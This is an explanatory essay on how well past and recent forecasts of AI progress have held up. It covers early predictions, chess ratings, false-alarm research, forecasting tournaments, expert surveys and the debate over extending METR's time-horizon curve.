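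His advice also assumed that radiologists would be unnecessary once machines read images better than they do. Radiologists still have to choose the right tool, notice its mistakes and deal with cases it does not cover. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes the same point about work in general, that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves. Following the advice would have done harm, because demand for scans already exceeds what the available radiologists can handle.

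Predictions about self-driving cars were wrong mainly about the date and the scale. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. Musk had a commercial interest in the prediction, which was a good reason to discount it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to several other American cities. Cars can drive themselves in some places, but most still need a human driver.

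In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity says that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as a normal car. He thinks AI in healthcare is closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026. If he is right, the current demand for radiologists is weak evidence about the more distant future.

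### Whether these forecasts extended a trend

None of the famous predictions extrapolated a measured trend. Simon and Newell appealed to a few recent programs and the speed of research. Good reasoned from the brains of lizards and babies to the likely cost of a machine. Minsky came closest to citing a trend when he said in 1961 that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years earlier. But he had no scale for measuring difficulty, and two or three years is a short record. These failures are therefore evidence against confident guesses by experts, but only weak evidence against extrapolating from data.

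The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 did use data. Hans Moravec, who made two of them, and David Waltz extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the human brain's. That extrapolation was safer than the other assumption they needed, that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon be about as intelligent. Data on computing power could not establish this. Minsky had even thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as that computer but did not come close to matching people in such areas.

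Chess is a better test because programmers can measure a program's strength from its results. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a 400-point advantage means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains the same number of Elo points each year, this ratio grows exponentially against a fixed opponent.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's Swedish Chess Computer Association rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose in roughly a straight line, with no sign of a lasting slowdown during the second AI winter. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress, and faster hardware probably explains part of it.

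*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a list of chess program ratings that starts at 1,631 Elo points in 1984. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program overtook the highest-rated human in 2006. The best human players then had about 2,800 points, so programs had gained about 53 points a year. At that rate, the ratio of a program's score to that of an opponent of fixed strength doubles every 2.3 years.

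People who followed the progress of chess computers could forecast well. The preface to *ComputerChess History*, written around 1990, says that only the best computers played at master level in the early 1980s, but that shop-bought machines had since reached that level and the best computers occasionally beat top grandmasters. It called the defeat of the world champion "in sight" about seven years before it happened. Simon and Newell had made the same prediction when programs could barely play and there was no record of improvement to extrapolate.

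However, chess is only one example, and progress in it is unusually easy to measure. The Swedish ratings begin after the first AI winter, so they don't cover the 1970s. Companies also sold chess computers to the public, which may have protected progress from cuts to research funding. Part of the programs' improvement came from running on newer, faster computers. Progress may well have stalled in fields without comparable ratings.

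Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do little else, although many early researchers had believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Someone who extrapolated the trend in chess programs' strength in 1984 would have been roughly right about chess, but could still have been decades off about general intelligence. The same problem arises whenever a forecaster uses a benchmark to predict something broader than the benchmark measures.

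It is hard to calculate a base rate of failed AI predictions from these cases, because people remember and repeat the most embarrassing ones. Even Muehlhauser's larger collection is not very diverse. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many of the forecasts were also for dates that had not yet arrived. Forecasts that tournaments have scored since 2022 are a better guide to recent accuracy.

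### What false alarms do to trust

Failed predictions might make people ignore later ones. Most of the research on this concerns weather warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*).

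A computer advised the student participants on each of 60 nights. For some it recommended salt when the chance of freezing was 10%, and for others it waited until the chance was 20%, 30% or 40%. The table shows the results for the 354 students in the analysis, apart from a control group that received no advice. The missed nights follow from LeClerc's counts of recommendations and false alarms.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
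|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust fell as false alarms increased. It differed by a little under half a standard deviation between the top and bottom rows, a moderate effect. Students trusted the computer most when it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They followed the advice more closely at the 20% and 30% settings than at either extreme. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decisions.

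Stating the probability of freezing helped more. Across all four settings, it raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and reduced the expected cost of the students' decisions from $1,052 to $1,002 a night. Every group saw more false alarms than correct warnings, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a source that is usually right.

Field studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning and compared their behaviour with their county's false-alarm rate over three years. Where that rate was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were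 about 39% lower. These percentages are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical models, which adjusted for age, family circumstances and other differences.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result. Almost two-thirds of residents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, and a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict residents' impressions after adjusting for other factors. It is hard to see how false alarms could have made people complacent if they had not noticed them. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the models left out.

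*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual share of false tornado alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average share was about 87%, so few respondents had experienced reliable warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, however, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

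This research makes it plausible that failed AI predictions reduce trust in later ones, but none of these studies tested that. Tornado warnings come repeatedly from one agency, and people learn within hours whether a tornado arrived, whereas AI predictions come from many people using different methods, and some take decades to be proven wrong. Someone who distrusts a forecast made in 2026 because of what Simon predicted in 1957 is judging a whole field by a few of its members. That may be reasonable for readers who cannot tell good forecasters from bad ones, but it differs from losing trust in a single warning system.

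False alarms are also not always mistakes. In the salting experiment, the best setting produced false alarms 64% of the time, because an untreated frost cost five times as much as salt. Similarly, someone who gives AI developments a 20% chance of happening by a certain date should expect four out of five not to happen by then. This defence does not apply to Simon and Minsky, who stated their main predictions without probabilities.

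People seem willing to distinguish reasonable warnings that turn out wrong from warnings given without good cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents what a false alarm was, 41% described the first and 35% the second. Failing to warn of a real danger can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 led to lasting criticism. A forecaster who keeps quiet about AI for fear of another false alarm risks losing trust if the danger turns out to be real.

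## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

A forecasting tournament gives a fairer record than a collection of famous predictions, because its organisers collect everyone's probabilities in advance and later score them all. Since 2022, participants in tournaments and similar panels have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, the opposite of Simon and Minsky's mistake. The main exceptions are some one-year forecasts by people who followed the field closely, and forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy.

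### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, as well as nearer-term developments in the same fields. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the biological questions with the institute. The organisers looked for experts in university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so unusually many of them probably already worried about such risks.

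Participants first made forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and gave participants an incentive to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

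Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates, but this did not happen. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert 2046. In a survey after the tournament's months of argument, superforecasters gave a 13% chance, and experts a 25% chance, that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or change the world as profoundly as that would.

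### What the AI forecasts cost

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Three questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

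The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The table shows the Brier score for the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
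|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is a little unfair, because a low probability is the right answer for an event that rarely happens. If AI had not won gold by 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have scored better than the experts' 8.6%, but only by 0.007. Because AI did win, the superforecasters' forecast scored worse by 0.12. Their lower forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5.5%.

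A logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence more heavily. In one version, each halving of the probability given to an event that then happens adds one point to the penalty. Under this rule, the experts' olympiad forecast receives a penalty of 3.5 points and the superforecasters' forecast receives 5.4. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty.

The results are weak evidence that the experts were better than the superforecasters at forecasting AI. Multiplying the probabilities together makes them 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but this assumes the four outcomes were independent. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. If we treat them as a single question, the ratio falls to between two and four.

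The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

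Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports extrapolation as a default, but provides little evidence about how well it works when a technology is moving fast.

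Forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters gave very low probabilities to the scores AI later achieved.

Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it does not show whose views are right. Some disagreements about AI will be easier to judge in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. AI experts gave 9%, but only five of them answered.

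### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach many more specialists than tournaments, but respondents spend less time on each question and have no prize to win. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, and repeated the survey with about 740 researchers in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander scored both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023.

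The 2016 survey looked impressive. AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and was late for another six. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the same year Alexander judged that it could. The 2022 survey did much worse, with nine milestones early and none late. No forecast could have been late when Alexander scored them, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, but in Alexander's judgment it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

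Alexander suspects that many respondents simply chose a distance that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for a typical milestone moved three years later, although six years had passed and AI had improved a great deal. Someone who always says "in about six years" will look accurate only once, so the success of the 2016 forecasts may have been partly luck. The answers also depended on the wording. Grace meant to ask the same thing in two ways, but in 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and to be able to take over every occupation only by 2138.

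A survey from December 2024 produced an even larger error. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people had solved only one of them. AI solved another in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The median forecast was about 28 years too late.

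### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel that answers new questions every month can show whether forecasters learn from such surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

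The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with results reported by Todd and the institute. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming problems. The third row shows the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

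| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would mean about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Still, the experts had not expected AI to reach 33% until the end of 2030.

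Forecasts of AI use were also somewhat low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but that the actual figure was 5.7%. That gap may not mean much, since estimates for late 2024 already ranged from 1.6% to 6.6%.

The medians also hide wide disagreement among the experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so those who worked closer to the technology did not generally expect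 faster progress.

Panel members have since raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, they rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

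The panel also forecast AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050. Treating that date as having a 50% chance, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047, so they were no longer the more cautious group on this question.

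### Company leaders

Todd compared these groups with the heads of AI companies over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the company heads were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read the company heads' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well.

Todd has a stake in the question. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also thinks his own forecasts have been too slow. When he joined the expert panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. AI passed that score before the end of 2025. He had also given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

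AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, gives a less favourable count. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and three by company leaders. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.

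Both comparisons are informal. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and Todd gives no complete list of what company leaders said. The leaders and the panel also answered different questions, and the leaders often gave no probability. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty when it compares forecasters who answered different questions, as its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. Nobody has done this for company leaders, so Todd's ranking is plausible but unproven.

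It is hard to judge how much to discount what AI company leaders say. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. He had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but he also knew what his company's unreleased systems could do. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says that the biggest influence on his own forecast was how seriously he took Hassabis's remark. Mayland gave a 40% chance of an AI solution by 2030, while the panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%. Hassabis was almost right about the date, though a rival company found the solution.

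### Forecasts that came close

The strongest evidence that people can forecast AI well comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the results with the organisers. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

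| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
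| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast missed by a wide margin. The respondents also judged their uncertainty well on the benchmarks. They could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and for each benchmark between 70% and 87% of these ranges did. For revenue, only 58% did.

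Some respondents made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the close overall median combined errors in opposite directions. Even so, the survey's respondents came much closer on FrontierMath than the expert panel, most of whose members expected a score below 32% a year later.

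The respondents' belief in rapid progress does not seem to explain this. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was not significant. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much they matter.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects had mixed results. The AI Digest respondents thought public concern would grow much more than it did, but underestimated revenue by almost half. Superforecasters later underestimated revenue too, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had reached $100 billion by July.

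Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The accuracy of these forecasts should count as much as the errors in the benchmark forecasts, although predicting little change in a national economy over a year or two is fairly safe. Forecasters disagree more about later decades. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, compared with 19% for the median expert.

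### Why so many forecasts were too low

Participants in the 2022 tournament had to write down their arguments, many of which Hadshar quotes. Members of one team explained their disagreement as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Those who took the long view cited some 75 years of optimistic AI predictions that had come to nothing, while those who expected faster progress cited the language models of the previous year or two. Another team warned in its summary that most of its members might "drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

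These arguments were about when general AI would arrive, which is still unsettled, so the benchmark results do not refute them. The arguments do suggest why superforecasters were cautious. Starting from a base rate had worked well for them in geopolitics, where most dramatic events do not happen in any given year. But the history of failed predictions about human-level intelligence is a poor base rate for a benchmark on which AI improves every few months.

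Mayland had the same difficulty with the Millennium Prize problems. He estimated that they had been around for about 100 years on average, and people had solved one in that time. This rate reflects the pace of human mathematicians, and he was unsure how well it applied to AI. He also noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so he gave only a 2% chance for 2027. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in 2026, but under that rule it cannot count before late 2028. Low forecasts for 2027 will therefore score well despite the proof, which is one reason to check a question's resolution rules before judging a forecaster.

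Many participants also expected progress to slow. In 2022, some argued that companies could not keep increasing their spending on AI at the recent rate, and one team noted that nobody can locate the turning point of an S-curve during its exponential phase. Todd gives a similar reason for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

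The panel's 2026 forecasts reflect the same expectation. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. If that means the end of 2030, the doubling time after 2026 would have to rise to more than three years. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking whether their answers were consistent.

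Todd's other explanation is that he had not fully appreciated how a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If scores follow an S-curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by a constant factor in each period. Suppose a score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 16% three years later. Doubling the ratio every six months instead takes it from 4:96 to 256:96, a score of 73%. Someone who extrapolates percentages in a straight line will therefore be most wrong about new, difficult benchmarks, where scores start low. This error resembles exponential growth bias, but it occurs in forecasters who are used to working with numbers.

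Epoch AI read respondents' explanations for their low Cybench forecasts and found that several had ignored the existing trend and just described the tasks as hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny.

Better arithmetic would have reduced the errors but not eliminated them. On FrontierMath, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems roughly doubled during 2025, or tripled if the starting point is Epoch AI's own lower score for o3. At that pace, the score would have reached between 55% and 61% by September 2026, but it actually reached 94%. S-curve reasoning can also produce forecasts that are too high. Some AI Digest respondents expected the top SWE-Bench Verified score to approach 90% because scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of the curve, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%.

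## The dispute over extending METR's time-horizon curve

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected growth in AI's time horizon to slow sharply after 2026. Other forecasters extend METR's curve, which has risen exponentially since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of human knowledge work. Critics doubt that the curve will continue, and some doubt that, even if it did, it would mean as much as people think.

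### How METR builds the curve

Most benchmarks are of little use for long-term comparisons, because AI soon solves nearly all the tasks and a harder benchmark has to replace the old one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so that one scale could cover both weak and strong systems.

METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains a list of commands. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each. In one task that takes a person just under an hour, the AI has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

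Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, and estimated the length themselves for 21 tasks. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. To summarise a system's results, they fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon. The task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than this horizon. If it is five times shorter, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, at 20% of five-hour tasks. This curve is S-shaped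 too, but it relates success to task length, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress over the years will level off.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The paper's first version, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The current version gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Extended further, the line reaches one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

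METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a system with a two-hour horizon won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

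The human times also depend on who does the work. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore closer to two hours' work for a newly hired freelancer than for someone who knows the project.

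### Growth since March 2025

The curve has become steeper. By August 2025 the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public AI models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

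The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, 20 months later. Reaching 27 hours in that time takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 47 hours. These figures need not agree exactly, because METR fits its trend to many models rather than two endpoints, and the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

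Forecasts that allowed for faster growth have also been wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case the faster recent pace continued. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But earlier expectations of even faster progress had been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved.

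The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and extends the curve at three different rates.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | about 2,700 hours |
| 4.2 months | October 2027 | about 1,400 hours |
| 7 months | mid-2028 | about 290 hours |

Even at the old doubling time, the trend now reaches a one-month horizon at the early end of the range of dates that Kwa and colleagues gave. The choice of doubling time moves that date by only nine months, but it changes the projected horizon two years from now by a factor of more than nine.

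It is also unclear what a horizon of 2,700 hours, or 16 working months, would mean. One of the paper's main authors points out in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI with such a horizon might be able to do a person's job alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so its data could not show which.

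### Work without checkable answers

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work. A computer scores them, so each one needs a clear goal and a definite answer. AI companies use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Training may therefore improve a model's performance on the benchmark more than on work that is harder to score.

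Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

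Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR later found exponential trends in several other domains, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Forecasters can still use the software curve for software, but they have no basis for applying its dates to office work in general.

In November 2026 METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at the design task. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above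 the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks that require judgement to estimate a doubling time for them.

Data from AI companies provide a more direct comparison with real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own employees gave to AI. The task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's curve were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to infer these estimates from the models' scores on a broader index of AI capability, so they are less reliable than direct measurements.

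Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible, whatever their length. An AI would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. On the fitted curve described above, an AI reaches 80% on tasks five times shorter than its 50% horizon, but reaches 94% only on tasks 25 times shorter. The impossible requests would therefore make the same AI's measured 80% horizon five times shorter. This could explain a substantial part of Naam's gap, but not all of it.

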